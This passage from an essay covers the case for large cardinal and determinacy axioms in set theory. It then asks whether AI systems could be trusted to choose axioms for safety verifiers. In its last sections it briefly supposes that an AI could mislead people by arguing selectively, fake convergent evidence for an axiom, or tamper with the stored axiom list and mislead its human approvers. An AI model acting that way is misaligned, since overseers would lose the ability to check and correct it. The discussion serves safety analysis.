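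A third question is about *uniformization*, which means choosing, from a set of points in the plane, one point on each vertical line that meets the set. Can the points always be chosen so that they form a set no harder to define than the original?

Mathematicians had worked on these questions since the early twentieth century, and in 1925 Nikolai Luzin said that "one will never know" some of the answers. The table shows why progress stopped. In it, Σ₁ sets are projections of closed sets, Π₁ sets are complements of Σ₁ sets, Σ₂ sets are projections of Π₁ sets, and so on. V = L, a rival axiom based on Gödel's work, is the claim that the universe contains only sets built in a particular step-by-step way.

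| Question | ZFC alone proves | ZFC with V = L | ZFC with PD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Which projective sets are Lebesgue measurable? | All Σ₁ and Π₁ sets are | Some Σ₂ sets aren't | All are |
| Which are countable or contain a perfect set? | All Σ₁ sets are or do | Some Π₁ sets aren't and don't | All are or do |
| For which classes does uniformization work? | Π₁, Σ₂ | Π₁, Σ₂, Σ₃, Σ₄ and so on | Π₁, Σ₂, Π₃, Σ₄ and so on |

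V = L also settles these questions, so settling them isn't enough to justify PD. Peter Koellner, who sets out the case for such axioms in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Large Cardinals and Determinacy* (2013), reports that many specialists find PD's answers more plausible. ZFC proves that the simplest projective sets are well behaved, and PD extends this good behaviour to all projective sets. PD also continues the alternation between Π and Σ, which stops under V = L.

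### Woodin cardinals

Large cardinal axioms also support PD. The relevant ones describe elementary embeddings of the universe of sets, V, into inner models. An *inner model* M is a part of V that contains all the ordinals and satisfies the axioms of set theory. An *elementary embedding* j from V to M assigns to every set x a set j(x) in M, so that whatever is true of x in V is true of j(x) in M. If j moves any ordinals, the first one it moves is a *measurable cardinal*. An axiom is stronger the more closely it requires M to resemble V.

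Woodin cardinals, named after the set theorist Hugh Woodin, require many such embeddings. A cardinal δ is a Woodin cardinal if, for every function f from the ordinals below δ to the ordinals below δ, there is a cardinal κ below δ such that

- f takes ordinals below κ to ordinals below κ, and
- some elementary embedding j from V to an inner model M moves κ first, and M contains every set in the stage of V numbered j(f)(κ).

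This definition doesn't involve games or shadows, but in 1985 Martin and John Steel proved that if there are n Woodin cardinals with a measurable cardinal above them, then all Π₍ₙ₊₁₎ sets are determined. So infinitely many Woodin cardinals imply PD. Together with Woodin's work, their result showed that infinitely many Woodin cardinals with a measurable cardinal above them all imply an even stronger axiom, which says that every set of reals in L(ℝ) is determined. L(ℝ) is an inner model that starts with the real numbers and repeatedly adds the sets definable from what is already there.

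Woodin also proved a kind of converse, that PD holds exactly when, for every n, there is a suitably well-behaved inner model with n Woodin cardinals. Anyone who accepts PD therefore has to accept that these inner models exist, though PD doesn't imply that the full universe contains any Woodin cardinals.

### Why agreement between different routes counts as evidence

In physics, several incompatible theories can fit the same observations. Koellner points out that set theorists can sometimes rule this out by proof. Woodin showed that if the sets in L(ℝ) have certain good properties, including measurability and a form of uniformization, then they are all determined. Any rival theory with these consequences must therefore also imply determinacy for L(ℝ).

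Determinacy for L(ℝ) also follows from axioms that people proposed for other reasons. One is the proper forcing axiom, under which certain objects exist whenever one could add them to the universe in a well-behaved way. Another concerns collections of "small" subsets of the first uncountable ordinal. These two axioms contradict each other, yet both imply determinacy for L(ℝ), which Koellner considers perhaps the strongest argument for it.

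Scientists argue similarly when different methods of measurement give the same value. If determinacy were only a convenient choice, it would be surprising for research on games, large cardinals and forcing all to lead to it. When two somewhat plausible claims turn out to be equivalent, the reasons for believing each also support the other.

But doubts spread in the same way, so someone who suspects that Woodin cardinals lead to a contradiction has a reason to suspect PD as well. If determinacy for L(ℝ) were inconsistent, every theory that implies it would be too. The agreement is good evidence for choosing PD over V = L, but weaker evidence that PD is consistent.

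### The line of consistency strength

Most of the theories that set theorists study form a single line when ordered by *consistency strength*, and some set theorists see this as another sign that large cardinal axioms are on the right track. A theory S is at most as strong as T in this sense if a fixed base theory proves that Con(T) implies Con(S). For example, ZFC with a measurable cardinal is stronger than ZFC with an inaccessible cardinal and weaker than ZFC with a Woodin cardinal. The definition does not require every two theories to be comparable.

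This is surprising because the ideas behind the axioms have little in common. Measurable cardinals came from questions about measuring sets, Ramsey cardinals from problems about colouring graphs, and compact cardinals from work on infinitely long formulas. Steel calls the line the "one road upward". If mathematicians who start from such different questions keep arriving at axioms on the same line, that may be a reason to think the axioms are true.

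In *The Consistency Hierarchy Thesis*, Meadows (2025) calls the evidence for this pattern essentially empirical. Many comparisons are still missing; for example, the exact strength of the proper forcing axiom is unknown. But the pattern would explain why strong theories rarely contradict each other about concrete mathematics. Set theorists usually compare two theories by building a model of one from a model of the other, and their methods don't change which statements about whole numbers are true. Meadows concludes that large cardinals are an essential tool for studying strong theories, but declines to argue that the axioms are true.

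The set theorist Joel David Hamkins challenges the pattern itself. Logicians have long known how to construct theories that don't fit into the linear order of consistency strength, but the usual examples rely on self-referential sentences that set theorists dismiss as unnatural. In *Nonlinearity and illfoundedness in the hierarchy of large cardinal consistency strength* (2025), Hamkins looks for examples that are harder to dismiss.

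One is the *cautious* list of ZFC's axioms. Somebody writes down the axioms one by one, but stops on finding a ZFC proof that ZFC is inconsistent. If ZFC is sound, there is no such proof, so the list goes on forever and contains exactly the axioms of ZFC. But the claim that the cautious list is consistent is weaker than Con(ZFC). If ZFC were inconsistent, the list might stop before it contained enough axioms to produce a contradiction, and so be consistent anyway. A more cautious list also stops on a ZFC proof that ZFC proves itself inconsistent. The claim that this list is consistent is weaker still, and the weakening can continue forever. Other versions, with different reasons for stopping, give claims whose strengths can't be compared.

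Hamkins argues that these lists are natural, because anyone who found such a proof would stop and think again. That reasonably describes what people would do, but set theorists don't usually think of a theory as a policy for writing it down. Meadows rejects several of Hamkins's examples as unnatural and doubts that anyone can settle the dispute without defining "natural".

Hamkins's argument about methods seems harder to answer. Showing that two theories S and T are incomparable requires one model where S is consistent and T isn't, and another where T is consistent and S isn't. Since consistency is an arithmetical claim, the two models must differ in what is true about whole numbers. The usual methods never change that, so they can't reveal incomparable theories even if there are many. Hamkins calls this confirmation bias. He adds that set theorists often created new large cardinals by strengthening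 old ones, so it's no surprise that these can be ordered by strength.

Even if the theories lined up perfectly, that wouldn't show they are consistent. If T is inconsistent, the base theory can prove this by checking the contradiction, and can then trivially prove "if T is consistent, so is S" for every S. An inconsistent theory therefore fits at the top of the line, and one axiom seemed to belong there until somebody refuted it.

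### The refutation of Reinhardt cardinals

Since large cardinal axioms get stronger as M gets closer to V, the obvious next step is to let M be V itself. In the late 1960s, William Reinhardt proposed the axiom that there is an elementary embedding j from V to V that moves some ordinal. The first ordinal j moves is called a *Reinhardt cardinal*. In 1971, Kenneth Kunen published a proof that the axiom of choice rules out such an embedding.

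The argument goes roughly as follows. Let κ be the first ordinal that j moves, and let λ be the limit of κ, j(κ), j(j(κ)) and so on. Applying j takes each term of this sequence to the next, so j(λ) = λ.

1. By the axiom of choice, there is a function F that assigns an ordinal below λ to every countably infinite subset of λ, and does so very thoroughly. If a set A of ordinals below λ has λ members, F takes every value below λ on the countably infinite subsets of A.
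2. Since j preserves truth and j(λ) = λ, the function j(F) has the same property.
3. Let A be the set of all j(α) for α below λ. It has λ members, so it has a countably infinite subset s with j(F)(s) = κ.
4. Every member of s has the form j(α), so s = j(t) for some countably infinite set t. Then κ = j(F)(j(t)) = j(F(t)).
5. So κ is j of some ordinal. But j leaves every ordinal below κ where it is and moves κ and everything above it to ordinals larger than κ. So no ordinal goes to κ, which is a contradiction.

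Step 3 works only because the embedding goes to V. A smaller inner model might not contain the set A.

Reinhardt's axiom naturally continued a successful pattern, and nothing about it looked wrong before the proof. Woodin first derived PD in 1979, before the work on Woodin cardinals, from a series of even stronger embedding axioms. Kunen's result shows that most of these are inconsistent with the axiom of choice, and Koellner reports that there is now reason to think they are inconsistent even without it. PD survived because mathematicians later derived it from much weaker assumptions, but the 1979 derivation shows that inconsistent axioms can have attractive consequences.

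Supporters of large cardinals can reply that Kunen's proof shows that testing can expose a flawed axiom, since mathematicians found the flaw in an ambitious one within a few years. Woodin cardinals are far weaker, and their inner models have a detailed theory in which a contradiction might have turned up. This is a good reply, but it supports an axiom only as far as people have tested it.

### Who verifies the consequences?

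Gödel wanted an axiom's consequences to be "verifiable", but most of the consequences cited in support of PD aren't, in any ordinary sense. Nobody can check by calculation that every projective set is measurable, and ZFC can't prove it. If we believe this consequence because we believe PD, it can't also be evidence for PD.

Koellner answers that such consequences have some plausibility before anyone considers PD, and that theorems connecting them strengthen the case for it. This avoids circularity but relies on judgements of plausibility, which have been wrong before. It once seemed plausible that no continuous curve could fill a square and that a ball could not be cut into finitely many pieces and reassembled into a larger one, but both claims are false.

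Some consequences are easier to verify. In 1970, Martin proved that if there is a measurable cardinal, then all Π₁ sets, including all Borel sets, are determined. Four years later, he proved the Borel result in ZFC alone. This resembles a successful prediction in physics, because a strong axiom led to a claim that mathematicians later confirmed from assumptions they already accepted.

Such successes are some evidence for an axiom, but an inconsistent theory can also make correct predictions. A false prediction about whole numbers would count heavily against an axiom, since a calculation might show that the prediction is false.

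### Feferman's dissent

Solomon Feferman, whose work on reflection came up earlier, denied that mathematics needs these axioms. He thought the natural numbers are a clear structure but the idea of an *arbitrary* set of them is inherently vague. On his view, questions about PD or CH may have no definite answers, in which case nothing could count as evidence for the right one. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Large Cardinals and Determinacy* places him, with Leopold Kronecker and Hermann Weyl, in a long tradition that grants real existence only to the natural numbers. Feferman also argued that systems no stronger than PA are enough for nearly all the mathematics that science uses.

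Koellner replies that the word "clear" is unclear, and that a feeling of clarity is a weak basis for deciding which parts of mathematics are objective. He compares Feferman's position with the view that physical theories are only useful fictions for predicting observations. Physicists usually think they can have good reasons to prefer one theory over another even when observations can't yet decide between them.

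The comparison helps only if there is something for set theories to be right about, which is the point in dispute. The theorems about determinacy show that PD is the best choice for anyone who wants a well-behaved theory of definable sets. They don't show that the universe of sets has to be well behaved, and Feferman could accept all of these theorems.

But Feferman's objection leaves open whether ZFC with infinitely many Woodin cardinals is consistent. He accepted that every arithmetical statement is definitely true or false. The claim that this theory is consistent is arithmetical, so he would agree that the question has an answer, whatever he thought of the cardinals.

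### What decades without a contradiction show

A contradiction would refute a large cardinal axiom, even though nobody can check directly whether the cardinal exists. But a search can never confirm that there is no contradiction, because infinitely many proofs will always remain unchecked.

In principle, the shortest contradiction in an inconsistent theory could be too long to find. For example, let B be the sentence "PA has no proof of B that is shorter than 10¹⁰⁰ symbols". If PA had such a proof, B would be false, and PA could show this by checking the proof, so PA would be inconsistent. So if PA is consistent, B is true, and PA can prove it by checking that no shorter text is a proof of B. Adding the negation of B to PA therefore gives an inconsistent theory. But any contradiction in that theory would give a proof of B in PA, so it must be at least about 10¹⁰⁰ symbols long. Mathematicians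 could work in the theory for billions of years without finding one.

In this case a short argument from outside reveals the problem. Mathematicians also search for contradictions by looking for weak points, as Kunen did, and by developing an axiom's consequences to see whether they fit together, rather than by listing texts.

How much a clean record shows depends on how likely they were to find a contradiction if there was one. Suppose somebody starts out thinking that an axiom has a 50% chance of being consistent, and that mathematicians would by now have found any contradiction with a probability of 90%. Since they haven't found one, the chance that the axiom is consistent rises to

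0.5 / (0.5 + 0.5 × 0.1) ≈ 91%.

If they had only a 50% chance of finding it, the figure is 67%. Nobody knows the right number. Russell found the contradiction in Frege's system about nine years after Frege published its axioms, and Kunen refuted Reinhardt's axiom even faster. Woodin cardinals have survived about four decades of close study. Their survival is encouraging, but the known contradictions are a biased sample, because they include only those short enough for people to find.

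An inconsistent theory may still be usable for safety proofs if its shortest contradiction is very long. Suppose a theory T proves that a program never enters a bad state, but the program does so at step n. T can also prove that the program enters the bad state, by retracing the run, and the two proofs together form a contradiction. Its length is roughly that of the safety proof plus that of the retracing. If each step takes 1,000 symbols to retrace and T has no contradiction shorter than 10³⁰ symbols, a program with a short safety proof must stay safe for about 10²⁷ steps, or about 30 billion years at a billion steps per second. However, people have only failed to find a contradiction in T over decades of work, and nobody has shown that there is none shorter than 10³⁰ symbols.

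### Three demands on an axiom

One can ask for three things when adding an axiom to ZFC, each stronger than the one before:

1. The resulting theory is consistent.
2. Everything it proves about whole numbers is true.
3. The axiom itself is true.

ZFC plus the negation of Con(ZFC) meets the first demand if ZFC is consistent, but it doesn't meet the second. ZFC plus CH and ZFC plus the negation of CH prove exactly the same statements about whole numbers, so if ZFC meets the second demand, both of them do. But they can't both meet the third, because CH and its negation can't both be true.

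Which demand matters depends on what a verifier wants to prove.

| Claim | What the theory has to be |
|---|---|
| The agent never does X | Consistent |
| The agent eventually presses the button | Right about whole numbers |
| The agent answers every request | Right about whole numbers |
| Every projective set is measurable | True of sets |

The first row assumes that a calculation could detect X and that we have a full description of the program. By the earlier argument about retracing a run, a consistent theory that includes basic arithmetic can't prove such a claim if it is false. This also holds when the claim covers every possible series of inputs, because a violation would show up after finitely many inputs.

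So an engineer who uses Woodin cardinals to prove that an agent never does X needs to know only that ZFC with Woodin cardinals is consistent, not that Woodin cardinals exist. Much of the extrinsic case for PD instead gives reasons to choose PD over V = L. The measurability of projective sets may help to show which axiom is true, but it has little bearing on whether the agent ever does X.

The engineer could even avoid the large cardinal axiom. Let T be ZFC with Woodin cardinals, and let the verifier use ZFC plus the single arithmetical statement Con(T). If T proves that the agent never does X, ZFC can verify that proof and formalize the argument above, so ZFC plus Con(T) also proves this. Steel calls this approach the "instrumentalist dodge", because it uses large cardinals without claiming that they exist. Hamkins shows that it loses some of T's other theorems. For example, T proves that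 every arithmetical theorem of ZFC is true, but ZFC plus Con(T) doesn't, if that theory is consistent. The lost theorems could matter for claims like the two in the middle of the table, but not for claims that the agent never does something.

Adding only the statement that a theory is consistent, instead of the theory's axioms, also helps a verifier that extends its axioms more than once. Two axioms can each be consistent with ZFC and still contradict each other. For example, V = L rules out measurable cardinals and therefore Woodin cardinals, so a verifier that adopted V = L and later Woodin cardinals could prove any program safe. True axioms can't conflict, but Feferman would say that we can't ask whether these axioms are true. Consistency statements are arithmetical. They can't contradict each other if they are true, and a finite proof could expose any that is false.

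## Could an AI system be trusted to adopt new axioms?

So far, people have weighed the evidence for new axioms, but AI systems could take over this work too as they get better at mathematics. In 2014, Paul Christiano and Benja Fallenstein discussed whether AI systems should do so. Christiano had helped to work out how an agent could assign probabilities to sentences about its own beliefs, and Fallenstein had proposed the consistency waterfall.

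### Can people leave the problem to the AI?

In *Stable self-improvement as an AI safety problem*, an essay on the website Arbital, Christiano argues that researchers may not need to work out in advance how an AI can trust its successors. If an agent shares our values and estimates everything as well as we do, it can also estimate how much good a successor would do, so it will decide whether to build one about as well as we could.

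One objection is that the first AI might have the wrong standards of reasoning. If its designers leave out a kind of reasoning that people accept, the AI will treat it as a mistake and build successors that reject it too. Christiano doubts this because he thinks an effective reasoner will accept whatever patterns of reasoning lead to correct predictions, about the laws of arithmetic as well as the laws of nature. People also trust themselves because they have seen how often they are right, not because of an axiom.

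This account works fairly well for Con(PA), which predicts that a search for a contradiction in PA will never find one. Con(PA) passes a test each time the search finds no contradiction. Its negation predicts only that the search will eventually succeed, which no finite search can refute and none has ever supported. An agent that learns from predictions therefore has a reason to prefer Con(PA).

In *Trustworthy automated philosophy?* (2014), Fallenstein accepts much of Christiano's argument. An AI that becomes 30% more efficient each time it improves itself is almost 14 times as efficient after ten improvements and 190 times after twenty. So an AI might need only tens of major changes before it was much better than people at making further changes safely. Each version could also watch the next for mistakes or signs of deception.

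But Fallenstein wasn't sure anyone could build a first agent that deserved this much trust. Its designers would need to be confident that it was pursuing the goals they gave it and would reason well about problems unlike any they had tested. Formal proofs can provide such confidence in many areas. For example, an AI that writes database software could use informal judgement to choose an algorithm, then prove that the finished program meets its specification. Poor judgement might make the software slow, but it would still be correct.

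Fallenstein doubted that any equally strong method exists for the reasoning needed to invent a large cardinal axiom or to switch from PA to the consistency waterfall. The old axioms can't prove that such a step is right, so Fallenstein had expected to keep such reasoning out of critical decisions. But Fallenstein thought proof wasn't necessary, and that it would be enough to trust the AI as much as we would trust a team of human researchers.

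Christiano replied that he didn't see "such a distinguished role for formal proofs". In his view, reasoning well in strange situations is part of making good predictions about the world, including other AIs. A system might predict well in some contexts and badly in others, but he thought the usual techniques could prevent this. He worried more about whether the AI would have the right goals.

Christiano's standard seems reasonable for most decisions, because an agent that is sometimes too optimistic can learn from its mistakes. But the standard seems too low for a verifier's axioms. If a verifier adopts one inconsistent axiom, anyone who finds the contradiction can prove that any program is safe. Christiano notes that bugs are most troublesome when an adversary is looking for them. He thinks AI design generally has no adversary, but a verifier that checks proofs from AI agents may well have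 one.

### Testing an AI's judgement

Yudkowsky suggested to Fallenstein that an AI could demonstrate its ability by proving fifty interesting theorems, which leading mathematicians would review for a month. Fallenstein objected that this wouldn't test every kind of reasoning the AI would need. It wouldn't show what the AI does when it discovers that its basic concepts don't fit the world, or when it has to stop treating itself as separate from its surroundings. The AI might also have a disastrous idea so rarely that no test would reveal it.

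Fallenstein proposed a wider range of tests:

- Give the AI simplified versions of those two problems.
- See how it handles the move from PA to PA + Con(PA).
- Put bad patterns of reasoning in its memory and see whether it rejects them.
- Ask it theoretical questions about AI design.
- Check that when it discovers a bad method of reasoning, it can withdraw every conclusion it drew from that method.

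The AI would have to do as well as a very smart person. Its designers would also have to understand how it reasons, so that they could expect it to behave the same way outside the tests.

The test with PA + Con(PA) would be too easy today, because a language model could repeat the right answer from a textbook. A harder version could use new theories with hidden flaws, such as theories of truth that become inconsistent only after many rounds of reflection. The testers would know the answers because they built the theories. But this would test only whether the system can detect kinds of flaws that people already know how to build.

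Fallenstein had "a lingering fear" that even if an AI passed every test, the real world might be different enough for something to go wrong.

### What do AI-written proofs show?

OpenAI has since done something like Yudkowsky's test on a much larger scale. On 6 October 2026, it released 722 math manuscripts by an unreleased model. The results came from an evaluation with about 4,000 problems, according to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model*. OpenAI withdrew three the next day because of a sign error, as Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026) reports. It also revised 14 others, according to Mint's *Why are mathematicians concerned about OpenAI's AI solving problems*.

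About 42% of the main results in the AI mathematics that OpenAI published come with a Lean proof, according to Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026). Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at MIT, expects most of the results to be correct or fixable, but he worries about the ones without a Lean proof. He also wants OpenAI to publish the problems that the model failed to solve. This would help people judge the model, since a list of successes doesn't show how often it goes wrong.

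If Lean's checker works and accepts a proof, the formal statement follows from Lean's rules and the axioms the proof uses. The written paper may still be wrong. *Navier-Stokes lost in translation* (2026) examined OpenAI's solution to a famous problem about fluid flow, and found that the Lean code doesn't faithfully translate OpenAI's paper, which in places claims more than the code proves. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI's approach to mathematics does not add up* reports that Anders Hansen, who led the study, still thinks the Lean code contains a solution. OpenAI says its models may have found two different proofs.

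The check also relies on Lean's logic without testing it. A model could write many correct proofs without having to judge whether an axiom is true, so although these results are strong evidence that AI can prove theorems, they are weak evidence that it can choose axioms.

In work published in 2025 and 2026, no AI system seems to have proposed or assessed new axioms for mathematics. The agent in *Self-Supervised Theorem Discovery in a Formal Axiomatic System* (2026) starts with fixed axioms for a simple logic and builds up a library of theorems. These can shorten later proofs, but they follow from the original axioms, so they don't let the agent prove anything it couldn't already prove in principle. *Artificial Intelligence and the Structure of Mathematics* (2026), which is closer to the subject, describes mathematics as a network of statements connected by proofs. It argues that the network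 of truths must have infinitely many starting points, which no program could list. It also suggests that AI could help to model how mathematics grows from its starting points, but this wouldn't settle which ones to accept.

### Proposing, arguing and admitting

Adopting an axiom involves three jobs: proposing it, arguing for it, and adding it to the list of axioms that the verifier accepts.

People can let an untrusted AI propose axioms, because a bad proposal only wastes time. AI may already have some of the skill needed to propose them. Several mathematicians suspect that OpenAI's model came up with some of its own problems, because the problems were so specific or went against what experts believed. OpenAI did not respond when Scientific American asked about this, according to Infobae.

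Arguing for an axiom takes more trust than proving a theorem. Lean can check a proof that the axiom has a certain consequence, but it can't check whether that consequence is a good reason to accept the axiom. An AI could also present the attractive consequences and leave out the rest. The case for determinacy is strong partly because people reached it from unrelated questions. An AI could fake this kind of support by inventing several principles that imply an axiom, then presenting their agreement as evidence.

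Letting an AI argue against an axiom is safer than letting it adopt one, because anyone can check a contradiction it finds. On 26 October 2026, OpenAI announced a disproof of the exponential time hypothesis, a conjecture about how fast any algorithm can solve a certain problem. Researchers had long assumed it was true, according to Hindustan Times. If the disproof is correct, an AI has refuted an assumption that people relied on, and they can confirm this without trusting the AI's judgement.

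### Questioning a more powerful AI

Some claims in an AI's argument might be too hard for a weaker verifier to check directly. In an *interactive proof*, the verifier instead asks the prover a series of random questions that a dishonest prover is unlikely to answer correctly. *Provably Safe Artificial General Intelligence via Interactive Proofs* (Carlson, 2021) proposes using this method between people and AI, and between each generation of AI and the next, more powerful one.

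Suppose a colour-blind verifier has two wallets, and the prover claims that one is red and the other green. The verifier hides them behind her back, decides at random whether to swap them, and asks which is which. If the wallets look the same to the prover, he has to guess, and his chance of guessing right 20 times in a row is about one in a million. But if one wallet has a scratch, the prover can pass the test even if both are red, so the verifier still has to assume that they differ only in colour.

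Carlson also describes an interactive proof for claims about how many solutions a logical formula has. Take the formula "x or y", where 1 means true and 0 means false. The expression p(x, y) = x + y − xy equals 1 if the formula is true and 0 if it isn't. Its values in all four cases add up to the number of solutions, which is 3. Suppose a dishonest prover claims that there are 4.

1. The verifier asks for p(x, 0) + p(x, 1) as a formula in x. The right answer is x + 1, but its values at x = 0 and x = 1 add up to 3. To support the false claim, the prover has to send something else, such as 2x + 1, whose values add up to 4.
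2. The verifier picks a random number from 0 to 100, such as 7. The prover's formula gives 15.
3. The verifier calculates p(7, 0) + p(7, 1) = 7 + 1 = 8, which exposes the lie.

Two different straight lines meet at most once, so the false claim has at most a 1 in 101 chance of passing the check. A formula with 300 variables has 2³⁰⁰ cases, but the verifier needs only about 300 rounds. Each round removes one variable, and a lying prover almost always has to defend another false claim about what is left. The verifier can reduce the risk of error by choosing from a larger range of numbers.

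This could even provide some evidence about an axiom. One can write a logical formula whose solutions are the contradictions of up to N symbols in a theory T. If a prover could show that the formula has no solutions, the verifier would know that T has no contradiction that short. By the earlier calculation about long contradictions, this could be enough to make some safety proofs reliable for a limited time. But with this method, the prover would have to do an astronomical amount of counting even for contradictions of a few hundred symbols. The result would also be weaker than Con(T), which rules out contradictions of every length, and it wouldn't show that T's axioms are true.

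Carlson expects advanced AI to solve problems by adding axioms to larger and larger systems, but interactive proofs can't determine which axioms to add. In one of Carlson's schemes, the axioms describe permitted behaviour. Behaviour that doesn't follow from them may be unsafe, or the axioms may not cover it. Somebody then has to decide whether to add an axiom that permits it. Carlson accepts that nobody can yet state ethical axioms precisely in general.

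Carlson also suggests questioning several AIs that can't communicate and comparing their answers. This makes interactive proofs more powerful for precise mathematical claims. But agreement among AIs that an axiom is plausible would be much weaker evidence, since AIs with similar training might make the same mistake.

### What if people keep the final decision?

People could let AI systems propose axioms and argue for them, but keep the decision about which ones the verifier accepts. Some collections of Lean proofs already have fixed rules about which axioms are allowed. One collection, listed in the Lean package directory Reservoir, has 129 projects with about 900,000 lines of code. Automatic checks reject any project that uses axioms beyond Lean's usual three.

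Requiring people to approve new axioms causes delay, because the verifier can't use an axiom until they do. But the AI can still use the old axioms to prove that, if the new theory is consistent, a program is safe. People then only have to decide whether they believe the theory is consistent. The AI can also use a new axiom to guess which statements are true, then look for proofs that don't need the axiom.

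There is good reason to accept some delay in adopting a new axiom. Wrongly rejecting one leaves some safe programs uncertified until people change their minds, but accepting an inconsistent one may lead the verifier to approve a dangerous program, and removing the axiom later won't undo the damage.

However, people may find it hard to make the decision well. In October 2026, OpenAI said its model had solved part of a famous problem in mathematical physics with a proof of 1,147 pages. According to Hindustan Times, a committee of five physicists wants to be convinced the proof is correct before releasing it. An AI's case for a new axiom could be just as long and would be harder to check, because part of it would be a judgement about plausibility. People might approve axioms they don't understand.

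Fallenstein discussed a similar arrangement in the comments on the 2014 essay, using Milawa as an example of a system that keeps one part of itself fixed. Fallenstein thought a small layer that only people could change might work for an AI that helps programmers. It seemed "very problematic" for an AI that acts in the world, because the design treats the AI as separate from its surroundings. Such an AI might be able to alter the computer that stores the list of axioms, or mislead the people who approve changes to it.
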